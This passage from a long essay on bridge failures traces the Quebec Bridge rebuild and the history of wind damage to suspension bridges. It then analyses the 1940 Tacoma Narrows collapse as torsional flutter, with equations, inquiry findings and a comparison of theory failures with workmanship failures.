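The government took over the project and appointed a board of engineers. The new bridge kept the 1,800-foot span but had straight lower chords, which Schneider had recommended because they were easier to make and fit, and used nickel steel in many of the main members. Its heaviest chords had more than twice the cross-section of A9-L and far stronger latticing. It took about 132 million pounds of steel, compared with 74 million for the first design. Heavier trains account for some of the difference. As the commissioners had predicted, much of the rest was extra steel needed because engineers did not know exactly how strong a large column was.

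The builders also changed how they erected the suspended span, which was 640 feet long and weighed about 5,000 tons. They assembled it near the shore, floated it into position and began to lift it with hydraulic jacks, instead of extending it piece by piece from the cantilever arms. On 11 September 1916, when the span was a short way above the water, a steel casting that supported one of its corners broke. The span slipped off its supports and sank, and 13 men died.

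This accident had little in common with the first. A single part of the temporary lifting gear failed. No column buckled, the cantilever arms stood, and nobody had underestimated the weight. The lift was far larger than engineers were used to, so extrapolation may have contributed, but through the method of erection rather than the bridge's form or span. The builders made a replacement span, changed the bearings at its corners and raised it successfully in September 1917.

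## How the wind failures of early suspension bridges were forgotten

After the Quebec collapse, American engineers increasingly chose suspension bridges over cantilevers for their longest spans. Wind had damaged suspension bridges ever since British engineers began building them in iron, and about ten lost all or part of their decks in storms between 1818 and 1889. By the 1850s, engineers had found effective defences against wind. Later designers dropped these defences one by one, and the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had almost none when it opened in 1940.

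### Storms from Dryburgh to Niagara

Most of the spans in the table come from Fuller and Zollman, in *Galloping Gertie*, an essay for a physics textbook.

| Bridge | Date of damage | Span (ft) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dryburgh, Scotland | 1818 | 260 | Gale destroyed it within six months of opening |
| Brighton Chain Pier, England | 1833, 1836 | 255 | Deck twisted and broke in 1836 |
| Montrose, Scotland | 1838 | 432 | Hurricane made the roadway impassable |
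| Menai, Wales | 1826, 1836, 1839 | 580 | Slanting waves in the deck; both carriageways broken in 1839 |
| Wheeling, Virginia (now West Virginia) | 1854 | 1,010 | Deck heaved, twisted and fell into the river |
| Lewiston–Queenston, Niagara River | 1864 | 1,043 | Part of the floor blew down |
| Niagara–Clifton, near the falls | 1889 | 1,260 | Deck swayed violently and fell |

Fuller and Zollman also list bridges at Nassau in Germany (1834) and La Roche-Bernard in France (1852). They include the Union Bridge on the border of England and Scotland under 1821, but it still stands, so it cannot have been a total loss.

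At Wheeling, a reporter for the town's newspaper, the Intelligencer, watched the deck "lunging like a ship in a storm". He wrote that it rose almost to the height of the towers and twisted until about half the floor was nearly upside down, before the whole deck fell.

The two Niagara wrecks followed alterations. Workers disconnected the guys, the cables that tied the Lewiston deck to the gorge below, in early 1864 to save them from rising ice. A gale wrecked the bridge on 1 February, and a local newspaper, reprinted in the suspension bridge catalogue Bridgemeister, blamed the missing guys. At Niagara–Clifton, builders had widened the deck from 10 feet to 17 by June 1888, according to Michigan Tech's *First Falls View Suspension Bridge*. Dr John Hodge had to cross it on his hands and knees on the evening of 9 January 1889, according to Brock University Library, and the deck fell before dawn.

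### What engineers learned at Menai

Thomas Telford, who designed the Menai bridge, considered stiffening its roadway with trusses. He decided to add them only if experience showed they were needed, according to Billington and Deodatis in *Performance of the Menai Straits Bridge Before and After Reconstruction*. A gale broke hangers and joists a week after the bridge opened in 1826.

William Provis, Telford's resident engineer, described the motion in a paper that the Institution of Civil Engineers published in 1842. The builders had expected waves to run straight along the deck, lifting both edges together. Instead the crest crossed at a slant, so one edge was higher than the one opposite, and the deck twisted as well as bent. The twisting broke iron joists that could have withstood a straight wave. The deck moved most at the two points a quarter of the span from each tower, and much less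 at the centre. When one quarter point was at its highest, the other was at its lowest.

Provis tied the four lines of chain together. He reported in 1828 that the deck had moved by up to 18 inches before this change and never by more than 6 inches since. For ten years the bridge needed only occasional repairs. During a gale in January 1836, the bridge keeper estimated that the deck moved nearly 16 feet. Provis and a colleague recommended a stiffer roadway, but the bridge remained unchanged until a hurricane in January 1839 tore apart more than a third of its 444 hangers. Billington and Deodatis think Telford could have got the work approved after the 1836 gale had he not died in 1834.

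The new deck had timber beams above and below the planking, which increased its total depth from 1 foot 3 inches to 3 feet 4 inches. A solid beam deepened by that much would be about 19 times as stiff, but the actual gain depended on how well the bolts held the layers together. The design lasted 53 years without any reported failure.

Engineers agreed more readily on the need for stiffer decks than on the cause of the damage. Charles Pasley, who later approved the Dee Bridge, examined the wreck at Montrose and argued that wind striking the deck from below caused all such damage. He recommended deep trussed railings like those on Hammersmith Bridge in London, which stayed steady in the wind. Provis replied that the Conway Bridge in Wales was equally steady without them. Conway was built from the same patterns as the Menai Bridge, but its span was only 327 feet and it hung 15 feet above high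 water. Provis thought Hammersmith and Conway were steady because they were smaller than Menai and stood in low, sheltered positions. Conway's good record was therefore weak evidence about a larger and more exposed bridge of the same design.

John Scott Russell, a Scottish engineer and shipbuilder, compared the deck to a stretched string. A string can vibrate in two, three or more equal parts with still points between them, and a tie attached at a still point does not stop that vibration. At Menai, where the two halves rose and fell in turn, a single tie at mid-span would have done little. Russell wanted engineers to place ties according to the laws of vibrating strings. Provis doubted that these laws applied to a bridge, which was more like many strings of different materials and tensions bound together.

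None of them could calculate how wind set a deck moving, but they could limit the movement. At Montrose, James Rendel rebuilt the roadway with deep trusses, and the bridge stayed in use until about 1930.

### Roebling's weight, trusses and stays

John Roebling, a German-born engineer working in Pennsylvania, studied the published accounts of these failures. He concluded that a suspension bridge needed a heavy, stiff deck and stay cables, as Petroski explained in an exchange of letters with Levitsky, *Errors Bridge Centuries* (2009).

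A heavy deck is harder for the wind to move, and its weight pulls the cables tight, so they resist changing shape. In *Modern suspension bridges*, Drew credits Roebling with first recognising how a bridge's weight contributes to its stiffness. Stiffening trusses, which run along the deck, resist bending and spread a concentrated load over many hangers. The stays run straight from the towers to the deck, so the deck cannot drop without stretching them, whereas a curved cable can rise in one place and sink in another without stretching much.

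Roebling warned that weight could be harmful on its own, because a heavy deck that has started to swing carries more momentum. He thought this had happened at Wheeling.

He combined all three defences in his railway bridge over the Niagara gorge, which opened in 1855 with a span of 821 feet and carried trains for 42 years. He used them again at Cincinnati and in his design for the Brooklyn Bridge. His son Washington later added stays to the rebuilt Wheeling bridge. But because Roebling used the three together, engineers could not tell from the good record of his bridges how much each defence contributed, or whether a bridge would be safe without one of them.

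### How deflection theory made the truss look wasteful

Designers gave up the stays first, because stays and hangers shared the load in proportions that changed with temperature and were hard to calculate. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, finished in 1903, had no stays, but its trusses were 40 feet deep, one-fortieth of the span.

Its designers used the older elastic theory, which assumes that the cable keeps its shape when traffic crosses. On that assumption the bending in the truss at any point is

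M = M₀ − h × y,

where M₀ is the bending the traffic would cause in an ordinary beam, h is the extra horizontal pull it produces in the cables, and y is how far the cables hang at that point below a straight line between the tower tops.

In 1888 the Austrian engineer Josef Melan published the deflection theory, which allows for the cable's movement. If a train weighs down one part of the deck, the cable above it sinks by a distance v, and the full pull of the cable then helps to support the load:

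M = M₀ − h × y − (H + h) × v.

H, the pull due to the dead load, equals w × L² / (8 × f), where w is the weight per foot, L the span and f the sag of the cable at mid-span. The last term in Melan's equation relieves the truss, most of all on a long, heavy bridge.

A simple case shows how strongly this favours a thinner truss. Suppose a load pushes one half of the deck down and the other half up by the same amount, varying smoothly along the span. For each foot of movement, the resistance per foot of bridge is roughly

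4.9 × w / f from the cables,

1,560 × E × I / L⁴ from the truss,

where E and I have the same meaning as for the Quebec columns, applied here to the truss. If a designer doubles the span and the sag but keeps the same truss and the same weight per foot, the resistance of the cables halves and that of the truss falls to a sixteenth. Most of the steel in a deep truss would then do little to support traffic.

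This theory predicted the effects of traffic more accurately than the elastic theory did, and it changed suspension bridge design (Griggs 2022). Leon Moisseiff, who worked for New York's bridge department and later designed the Tacoma deck, applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909. The bridge's trusses were 24 feet deep, compared with 40 feet on the Williamsburg Bridge, whose span was only slightly longer.

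Designers still checked for wind, but they treated it as a steady horizontal push. In 1933 Moisseiff and Frederick Lienhard extended the deflection theory to this sideways load. When wind pushes a hanging deck sideways, the hangers tilt and pull it back with a force per foot of about

w × u / s,

where u is the sideways movement relative to the cables and s the length of the hangers. The cables therefore carry part of the wind load, and the deck can be narrower. The calculation was sound for the load it described. But as *Aerodynamic stability of bridges* (1950), a thesis from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, observed, designers had overlooked the wind's lift and its tendency to overturn the deck. Roebling had wanted a stiff deck partly to prevent waves and twisting. Once designers sized the truss for traffic and a steady side wind, nothing in their calculations represented that purpose.

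### Thinner and lighter decks

The table shows how far the stiffening shrank relative to the span. The last two bridges had solid steel girders along their edges instead of open trusses.

| Bridge | Year | Main span (ft) | Depth of truss or girder (ft) | Span divided by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamsburg, New York | 1903 | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| Manhattan, New York | 1909 | 1,470 | 24 | 61 |
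| Delaware River, Philadelphia | 1926 | 1,750 | 28 | 63 |
| Ambassador, Detroit | 1929 | 1,850 | 22 | 84 |
| Golden Gate, San Francisco | 1937 | 4,200 | 25 | 168 |
| Bronx–Whitestone, New York | 1939 | 2,300 | 11 | 209 |
| Tacoma Narrows | 1940 | 2,800 | 8 | 350 |

The George Washington Bridge, whose chief engineer was Othmar Ammann, went furthest. It opened in 1931 with a span of 3,500 feet and no stiffening truss. It proved steady and was very heavy, at 31,000 pounds per foot. Its success supported leaving out the truss on a bridge that heavy, but the Golden Gate weighed about 21,000 pounds per foot, the Bronx–Whitestone about 11,000 and the Tacoma Narrows less than 6,000.

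The formula for the cables' resistance shows how much the lost weight mattered. The cables of the George Washington Bridge, which sag about 325 feet, would let the deck move about 2½ inches under an uneven load of the kind described above, peaking at 100 pounds per foot. At Tacoma, where the sag was a twelfth of the span, the same load would move the deck more than 9 inches. Designers had justified thinner trusses by the stiffness that a heavy deck gives the cables, and then made the deck lighter as well.

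Cost was one reason for this, but appearance also mattered. Petroski writes that aesthetic goals drove the design of several late-1930s bridges that then had trouble with wind. A shallow girder gave a bridge the slim profile that architects and the public admired.

### The moving bridges of 1938 to 1940

These bridges soon began to move in the wind. Russell Cone, the Golden Gate's engineer, watched waves run along its deck in a gale in February 1938. The Thousand Islands Bridge, between New York State and Ontario, opened that year and also moved, as did the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine a year later. David Steinman, who designed both of these bridges, added diagonal stays between their cables and decks.

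On the Bronx–Whitestone, Ammann's team tied the cables to the girders at mid-span and fitted friction devices at the towers to absorb some of the motion. They also ran stays from the towers to the deck, and in the 1940s workers added a stiffening truss. Petroski notes that engineers have since replaced the truss with fairings, which smooth the airflow around the girders.

Several of these repairs brought back parts of Roebling's method, but engineers treated the movement mainly as a nuisance to drivers. The bridges had large safety margins against the calculated loads and had survived every storm so far. Nobody could predict how much larger the movement might become. The Menai deck's movement had grown from 6 inches to nearly 16 feet, but only after ten years of use.

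### Lost knowledge or dismissed knowledge

Some writers believe that the designers of the Tacoma bridge did not know about the earlier failures. The Open University suggests that they might have avoided the disaster if they had realised why the Brighton pier collapsed in 1836. Four months after the Tacoma collapse, James Kip Finch, a professor of engineering at Columbia University, reviewed the history in *Wind Failures of Suspension Bridges: Evolution and Decay of the Stiffening Truss* (1941). He argued that the movements at Tacoma seemed new only because engineers had forgotten the earlier ones.

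But the record was easy to find. Accounts of the Menai, Montrose and Wheeling failures were in print, and Griggs describes the American wrecks as well documented at the time. In 1894 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers set up a board to determine the longest practicable suspension span, and its instructions mentioned wind pressure and oscillation. Moisseiff also had a link to the Niagara–Clifton bridge through Leffert Buck, who widened it in 1888 and rebuilt it within two months of its fall (Griggs 2021). Buck then became chief engineer of the Williamsburg Bridge, which was under construction while Moisseiff worked for New York City. Moisseiff very likely knew of the Niagara wreck, although that doesn't prove he studied it.

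The other explanation is that engineers knew of the failures but thought they no longer applied. A 1941 article in the British magazine The Engineer supports this. Excell reports in *This week in 1941 failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* that, according to the article, nobody had realised that forces that had destroyed shorter, lighter bridges would affect one as large as Tacoma. Petroski gives both explanations in his letter, writing that engineers forgot the lessons of the nineteenth century, but also that they evidently did not see Roebling's conclusion as relevant to modern structures.

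The second explanation fits the late 1930s better. By then designers had seen the decks of their own bridges move in the wind, and some had added stays in response, so they must have known about the problem. They also had a plausible reason to disregard the earlier failures. Many of those bridges had short spans and flimsy timber floors, and a much larger steel bridge would normally be heavier and so harder for the wind to move.

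That reasoning suited the George Washington Bridge but not the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. According to Billington and Deodatis, Telford designed the Menai chains for a total load, including traffic, of about 3,240 pounds per foot. The Tacoma bridge weighed less than twice that per foot, though its span was nearly five times as long as Menai's.

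## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940: twisting driven by a steady wind

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of 42 miles per hour. By the formula given for the Tay Bridge, that wind exerts a pressure of about 4½ pounds per square foot, less than half of what Bouch allowed for. The Tacoma deck could have withstood a much stronger steady push, but it broke because its twisting drew energy from the wind.

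### Eldridge's design and Moisseiff's

By the spring of 1938, Clark Eldridge, an engineer at the state highway department, had completed a design with stiffening trusses 25 feet deep. The state then applied for federal money. According to *1940 Narrows Bridge*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT), the Public Works Administration agreed to pay 45 per cent of the cost but required the state to hire a more prominent consultant. The state hired Leon Moisseiff, the leading American user of deflection theory. He told the agency that his changes would cut the estimated cost from $11 million to $7 million.

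| | Eldridge's design | Moisseiff's design | Golden Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main span (ft) | 2,600 | 2,800 | 4,200 |
| Depth of truss or girder (ft) | 25 | 8 | 25 |
| Span divided by depth | 104 | 350 | 168 |
| Width between cables or trusses (ft) | 39 | 39 | 90 |
| Span divided by width | 67 | 72 | 47 |

Traffic surveys justified only two lanes, so both men designed decks that were unusually narrow for their spans. The designs differed more in depth. Moisseiff replaced Eldridge's open trusses with shallower, solid steel girders, and his deck weighed only 5,700 pounds per foot.

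The girders contributed very little stiffness. If the wind lifts one half of the main span and lowers the other, the cables resist with about 120 pounds per foot of bridge for each foot of movement, and the girders add about 2 pounds. These figures come from the formulas in the previous section, using the girder stiffness listed in *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (Arioli and Gazzola, 2015).

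Theodore Condron, who reviewed the plans for the federal lender, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, questioned the narrow deck and suggested widening it to 52 feet. This would have lowered the ratio of span to width from 72 to 54, still above the Golden Gate's, but he deferred to Moisseiff's reputation. The contractors said nobody could build the piers as drawn, so the builders used Eldridge's piers under Moisseiff's deck.

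### Four months of vertical waves

The deck began to move in waves while the builders were still building the floor, and the waves returned at intervals until the day it fell. The inquiry later found that the waves had sometimes stressed the girders heavily, though without visible damage, and had put very high stresses on the mid-span ties joining the deck to the cables. Engineers had added these ties to reduce the movement. According to STRUCTURE magazine (2022), nobody believed the movement made the bridge unsafe.

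F. B. Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, studied the problem for the bridge's owners. He built a model of the whole bridge and a larger one of a short length of deck, which he tested in a wind tunnel. By early November he had suggested either cutting holes in the girders to let air through or fitting curved fairings to guide air around them. The bridge fell before anyone could do either.

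The fairings probably would not have saved the bridge. The inquiry found no conclusive evidence that they would have reduced the vertical waves, and some evidence that they would have made the deck less stable against twisting. Engineers were also considering diagonal stays from the tower tops. The inquiry thought these would have helped, but probably not enough for such a flexible deck.

### The morning of 7 November

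Early that morning the wind was blowing at 38 miles per hour. Farquharson watched the deck rise and fall 38 times a minute, through a total of about 3 feet, in nine or ten waves. Eldridge thought the deck was moving considerably less than it had on many earlier occasions.

A few minutes after ten, with the wind at 42 miles per hour, the vertical waves changed almost instantly to a slow twist that nobody had seen on the bridge before. The two halves of the span rolled in opposite directions, tilting the roadway by up to 45 degrees. Farquharson timed the motion with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) discovered in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that the familiar videos show 18 because the technicians who converted the film assumed the wrong camera speed.

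The three people on the bridge crawled to safety. Farquharson walked out to rescue a dog from an abandoned car, but it bit him and would not leave. At 11.02 a 600-foot length of roadway fell, and about six minutes later most of the remaining main span followed. The dog was the only casualty. Without the weight of the main span to balance the side spans, the towers leaned back 12 feet towards the shore.

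Investigators found that the steel band holding the mid-span ties to the north cable had slipped. When the two halves of the span roll in opposite directions, the middle of one cable has to shift towards one shore and the middle of the other towards the opposite shore. The ties had resisted that shift. Once the band slipped, the north cable could move more freely, and the span could twist more easily.

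### Torsional flutter

In torsional flutter, a steady wind feeds the twisting of a deck because the motion itself creates the forces that enlarge it. A computer simulation by Song, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, shows the sequence:

1. The wind meets the solid girder on the windward side and breaks away from its sharp edges.
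2. If the windward edge of the deck is rising, the air curls into a large vortex above that side of the roadway. Pressure inside the vortex is low, so the windward side lifts further.
3. The vortex drifts across the deck. When the tilt is greatest, the vortex is near the middle, where its suction has almost no turning effect.
4. The deck starts to roll back. By then the vortex is over the leeward side and lifts it, which speeds up the roll.
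5. The windward edge drops below level, a new vortex forms underneath the roadway, and the sequence repeats upside down.

The turning force therefore acts mostly in the direction the deck is already turning. A steady wind can drive this motion because the deck's movement sets the timing of the force.

A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare treats the deck as a single twisting body. Its equation has the form

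θ″ + (b − a) × θ′ + ω² × θ = 0,

where θ is the angle of twist, θ′ its speed and θ″ its acceleration. The term ω² is the deck's stiffness against twisting divided by its rotational inertia. Friction in the structure supplies b, which opposes the motion. The wind supplies a, which depends on the wind speed and, when positive, pushes the deck along. The size of the swings changes with time t as

e^((a − b) × t / 2).

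If a is less than b, the twist dies away. If a is greater, the total damping b − a is negative and each swing is larger than the one before.

In a light wind a is negative, so the air helps to stop the twist. Allan Larsen, a Danish engineer, calculated in 2000 that it changes sign at a wind speed of about

U = 4 × f × B,

where f is the twisting frequency and B the width of the deck. With 0.2 cycles a second and 39 feet, U is 31 feet per second, or 21 miles per hour. Song and colleagues found a similar threshold, between 3.56 and 4 times f × B.

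Friction raises the critical speed somewhat. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.0126 per second and that a grows by 0.002 per second for every mile per hour above 21. The total damping is then

0.0126 − 0.002 × (U − 21),

with U now in miles per hour. It reaches zero at about 27 miles per hour. At 42 it is −0.029, so each five-second swing is about 8 per cent larger than the last, and a tilt of one degree would grow to 45 degrees in a little over four minutes. The equation would let the twist grow forever. In a real deck other effects limit it, unless something breaks first.

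### Why this was not ordinary resonance

In ordinary resonance an outside force has a rhythm of its own, which happens to match the natural frequency of the structure. The equation becomes

θ″ + b × θ′ + ω² × θ = F × cos(Ω × t),

where F is the strength of the outside push and Ω its frequency multiplied by 2π. The swings are large only when Ω is close to ω, and even then they settle at a size of about F / (b × ω).

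The usual candidate for the outside force is vortex shedding. Even when a deck is still, vortices peel off alternately from its upper and lower edges, at a frequency of

f = S × U / D,

where D is the depth of the deck and S, the Strouhal number, is a constant for each shape. STRUCTURE magazine (2018) uses 0.11 for the Tacoma deck, and Song and colleagues obtained 0.111 in their simulation. A wind of 42 miles per hour moves at 61.6 feet per second, so with a depth of 8 feet the frequency is 0.11 × 61.6 / 8 = 0.85 cycles a second. Published accounts usually give about 1.

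| Motion | Cycles a second | Wind in which vortex shedding would match it |
|---|---|---|
| Vortex shedding at 42 mph | 0.85 | – |
| Vertical waves | 0.63 | 31 mph |
| Twisting | 0.20 | 10 mph |

The bridge twisted at less than a quarter of the frequency at which it shed vortices. If resonance with the vortices had caused the twisting, a wind of about 10 miles per hour would have set it off, and the bridge must have met such winds on many days without twisting. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan compared the two frequencies in a 1991 article written to correct physics textbooks. Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) restated their conclusion that the twisting was self-excited.

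During the twisting, vortices formed at 0.2 cycles a second because the deck was moving at that rate. The deck's rate came mainly from its cables and weight. The cable formula gives about 0.13 cycles a second for a vertical motion in two halves. Twisting has a higher frequency because it moves the metal near the centre line less than the metal at the edges. If the deck's weight is spread evenly across its width, the frequency rises by a factor of about 1.45, to 0.19.

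Shedding explains the vertical waves better. A deck that is already moving can make the vortices shed in time with its motion over a range of wind speeds, which engineers call lock-in. Song and colleagues attribute the vertical waves to lock-in, although their simulated deck moved at 0.78 cycles a second, faster than the 0.60 to 0.63 that witnesses recorded.

Olson and colleagues trace the resonance explanation back to a New York Times article of 9 November 1940. A popular classroom film and a widely used physics textbook repeated it in the 1960s, and Song and colleagues quote it from a 2016 fluid mechanics textbook. The distinction matters because a designer who expects resonance will look for danger near one wind speed, whereas flutter endangers a deck at any speed above the critical one and usually gets worse as the wind rises.

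### The 1941 inquiry

The Federal Works Agency appointed three engineers to investigate: Othmar Ammann, Theodore von Kármán, an expert on aerodynamics, and Glenn Woodruff. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff (1941), in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, reported on 28 March. STRUCTURE magazine reprints their conclusions, of which these matter most:

- The designers had provided for all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind, and the materials and workmanship were good.
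- The deck was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little of the energy of its own motion.
- Turbulence in the wind probably caused the vertical waves. Twisting, once started, tended to grow at higher wind speeds.
- The cable band was almost certainly the first part to fail, and its slipping probably started the twist.
- Rules for stiffness against static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces".

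The report also contained wind-tunnel tests in which a Professor Dunn of Caltech set a model section of the deck twisting and measured how the wind changed its damping. Scanlan considered this the most accurate account of the event and thought too few people had read it. WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* gives the board's explanation as the random action of turbulent wind, which covers the vertical waves but omits the board's findings about twisting.

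The board did not blame Moisseiff. It held that both federal agencies had been entitled to trust the design because of the consultants' experience and reputation. But Eldridge said that the blame "belongs on the designers". Ammann was not impartial, since he had worked closely with Moisseiff, his consultant on the Bronx–Whitestone Bridge, whose deck had also moved in the wind. Moisseiff said he was completely at a loss to explain the collapse, and he died three years later without designing another bridge.

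Ammann wrote afterwards that a structure of unprecedented size raises problems for which neither theory nor experience is an adequate guide, and that progress requires accepting some failures. This is hard to reconcile with the board's own report, which stated that engineers already knew enough to design a safe suspension bridge of any practicable span. They could make the deck heavier and stiffer, at greater cost. The board also acknowledged that wind had wrecked earlier suspension bridges, so experience had provided some guidance.

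### What started the twisting

Most engineers now accept that the wind added energy to the twisting through negative damping. Green and Unruh (2006) say in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge* that the evidence for this was always abundant. How the air produces that damping and why the twisting began when it did are less settled.

Billah and Scanlan could not directly connect the vortices with the change from positive to negative damping. Larsen tried to do so by adding up the work that each vortex does as it crosses the deck. A simplified version of his argument assumes that a vortex forms at the windward edge just as the deck passes through level, then drifts across at a constant speed and pulls with a constant force. The work it does on the twist is proportional to

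(1 − cos s) / s − ½ × sin s,

where s is 2π times the crossing time divided by the period of the twist. If the crossing takes exactly one period, the work is zero. If it takes slightly longer, the vortex slows the deck, and if it takes less time, the vortex drives it. Larsen's threshold of 4 × f × B fits this picture if vortices drift at a quarter of the wind speed. On 7 November the wind was blowing at nearly 8 × f × B, so each vortex would have crossed in about half a period and driven the twist strongly.

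The mathematician Joseph McKenna objected that the behaviour Larsen described never occurred at Tacoma. He also thought that Billah and Scanlan had explained how small twists grow, but not the sudden change from large vertical waves to large twists that witnesses saw.

Arioli and Gazzola therefore looked for the cause in the structure itself. In their model, which leaves out wind, the cables' resistance to twisting changes as the deck rises and falls. This has little effect when the vertical waves are small, but above a certain size the regular changes transfer energy from the waves into the twist, much as a child makes a swing go higher by standing and crouching. The model predicts that the twist will start when the deck's total vertical movement reaches 3.8 metres with nine waves along the span, or 3.3 metres with ten, but only at 10 metres when the deck moves in two halves. This would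 explain why the bridge had survived larger movements in other patterns.

Arioli and Gazzola say that these sizes match the movement that day, which they put at about 4 metres. But Farquharson's reading was 3 feet (0.9 metres), about a quarter of what their model requires. Unless the waves grew much larger in the last minutes, they were too small to set off the twist in this way.

Berchio and Gazzola (2014), in *The role of aerodynamic forces in a mathematical model for suspension bridges*, added wind to a simpler model and found that it did not change the threshold. However, their wind terms only let the vertical motion and the twist affect each other. They left out any force proportional to the twist's own speed, which drives flutter, so their result is not evidence against flutter.

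Song and colleagues tested the two explanations together. They combined Arioli and Gazzola's equations for the structure with a three-dimensional simulation of the air, and started with the deck at rest. Vertical waves appeared first, and then a growing twist at 0.19 cycles a second replaced them. The twist set in when the vertical motion had about 0.85 megajoules of energy, roughly a hundredth of the 82 megajoules that the structural theory requires. When they switched off the wind while the twist was still small, it stopped growing. When they prevented all vertical movement but left the wind on, the twist still grew, though slightly more slowly.

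These results strongly favour flutter over a purely structural cause, at least for waves as small as Farquharson measured. They do not explain the timing. The simulation left out friction in the structure, and its cables had no mid-span ties that could slip. It also treated the air as more viscous than it really is, although this should matter little for a deck with sharp edges.

The calculated threshold is so low that it doesn't explain why the bridge didn't twist sooner. In four months it must have stood in many winds above 21 miles per hour, or even above 27, without twisting. The mid-span ties most likely prevented this, because they resisted this particular twist until the band slipped. Engineers could test this explanation by adding the ties to the simulation and releasing one in a 42-mile-per-hour wind. If the simulated deck twisted while the ties still held, the slipped band would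 look more like an early result of the twisting than its cause.

### The replacement bridge and wind-tunnel tests

The state's new design returned to deep open trusses and roughly resembled Eldridge's. Farquharson tested both it and the 1940 design in a 100-foot-long laboratory built for the purpose. WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* says this work ran through the war and occasionally afterwards until 1947. The new bridge opened in October 1950 on the old piers, which the collapse had barely damaged. Its trusses are 33 feet deep, so its span is about 85 times its depth, compared with 350 times for the 1940 bridge. Steel gratings in the roadway let air through, which reduces the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the deck. According to ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*, the builders also installed hydraulic dampers, which increase b in the flutter equation. WSDOT reports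 that engineers who have studied Eldridge's original design believe it would have survived the wind of 7 November.

A federal advisory board, including Ammann, von Kármán and Farquharson, coordinated research on other suspension bridges during the 1940s. In the 1950s Farquharson and George Vincent tested models of deck sections from several bridges, and the Golden Gate model was strongly unstable in twisting. Engineers added bracing beneath the bridge's deck in about 1955, but in 2002 Scanlan still judged its stability only marginally acceptable.

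Scanlan and John Tomko turned such tests into a method of calculation in 1971. Engineers mount a short, rigid model of the deck on springs in a wind tunnel, set it moving, and measure how quickly the motion dies away or grows at each wind speed. From this they calculate the wind's contribution to the damping (a in the equation above) and the other forces that depend on the motion. They add these forces along the span to find the critical speed. For the Akashi Kaikyo Bridge in Japan, which had the world's longest span when Scanlan wrote, two teams predicted the behaviour of a complete 1:100 model to well within 10 per cent.

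Wind-tunnel tests are now routine for long bridges. WSDOT says the United States government requires them for every bridge built with federal money, though that can hardly include short highway spans. Scanlan knew of no comparable collapse since 1940, but he pointed out that the tests also require extrapolation. The flow around an object depends on its size and the speed of the air, and both are far smaller in the tunnel than at the real bridge. Engineers assume this matters little because air breaks away from a sharp edge at the same place at any scale, but Scanlan called that assumption mostly unverified.

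## Were the collapses failures of theory or of workmanship and oversight?

If careless work or weak supervision brought the four bridges down, more discipline would have saved them, and their unusual size or slenderness was almost incidental. If nobody knew enough to see the danger, discipline would have made little difference. Two questions help to tell these explanations apart:

- Would the bridge have stood if the builders had followed the drawings exactly and the owners had supervised and maintained it well?
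- Could a competent engineer of the day have calculated the danger from the drawings?

A collapse was a failure of workmanship or supervision if the bridge would have stood had it been built properly. It was a failure of theory if the bridge would have fallen anyway and nobody could have calculated why. Some bridges would have fallen even if built properly, from a weakness that an engineer could have calculated. Those collapses were partly failures of oversight, because a good check should have caught the design error.

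| Bridge | Would it have stood with perfect work and supervision? | Could an engineer of the day have calculated the danger? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, if the girder was too weak without its ties | Possibly, if the ties had stayed tight | Yes, roughly | Design and checking |
| Dee, if the girder buckled sideways | No | No | Theory |
| Dee, if a crack grew from the moulding | Only if inspectors had found the crack | No | Theory |
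| Tay | Uncertain | Yes, given a realistic wind pressure | Mixed |
| Quebec | Probably not | The weight, yes; the strength of the chords, in part | Mixed |
| Tacoma Narrows | No | No | Theory |

Whether the Dee collapse was a failure of theory or of oversight depends on its cause. Robertson calculated the girder's low safety margin for the inquest with a formula older than the bridge. Nobody could have calculated the margin against sideways buckling, because the first theories of it in beams date from 1899. American Scientist quotes James Sutherland, who called the Dee a case of "group myopia" among distinguished engineers and thought it wrong to blame one person. His view is fair if the girder buckled sideways, but less so if it failed because of the low margin, which anyone could have checked with simple arithmetic.

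At the Tay, parallel bolt holes would have strengthened the lugs, but the ties would then have failed instead, at only a slightly higher load. In Martin and MacLeod's model, the wind needed to break the bracing would have risen from 68 mph to only about 73. Estimates of that night's wind are too rough to show whether the difference would have saved the bridge. If fatigue caused the collapse, well-made holes and tight joints would have mattered far more.

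The Quebec designers could have added up the weight of the steel from their own drawings. The commissioners and Schneider disagreed about whether the designers could have calculated the strength of the chords. The loose joints were a fault of workmanship that contributed to the collapse, and supervision failed when the engineers let work continue while a chord was bending.

Tacoma is the clearest failure of theory. The builders did good work, and Moisseiff had provided for every force that designers usually considered. Aircraft engineers had a theory of wing flutter by the 1930s, but it assumed air flows smoothly over a thin surface, and at Tacoma the air broke away from the edges of the girders.

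Engineers can sometimes avoid a danger that they cannot calculate. Roebling did so with weight, trusses and stays, and the Quebec designers could have tested a model column by crushing it. Engineers in 1938 probably already had the equipment for the wind-tunnel tests that Dunn ran after the Tacoma collapse. Missing theory therefore doesn't explain why wind-tunnel testing began so late, although it does explain why nobody predicted the twisting.

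### What surveys of structural failures have found

Matousek and Schneider (1976), in *Untersuchungen zur Struktur des Sicherheitsproblems von Bauwerken*, studied 800 cases of damage to structures and sorted them by the phase in which the error occurred. They attributed 37 per cent to planning and design, 35 per cent to construction and 5 per cent to use. Most of the remaining cases had several causes or did not fit a single phase. Frühwald, Serrano and colleagues (2007) summarise these results in *Design of Safe Timber Structures*.

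For 723 of the cases, they also recorded whether anyone had considered the influence that set off the damage:

| How people had treated the influence | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Did not consider it | 26% |
| Considered it incorrectly | 26% |
| Considered it insufficiently | 16% |
| Considered it and accepted the risk | 22% |
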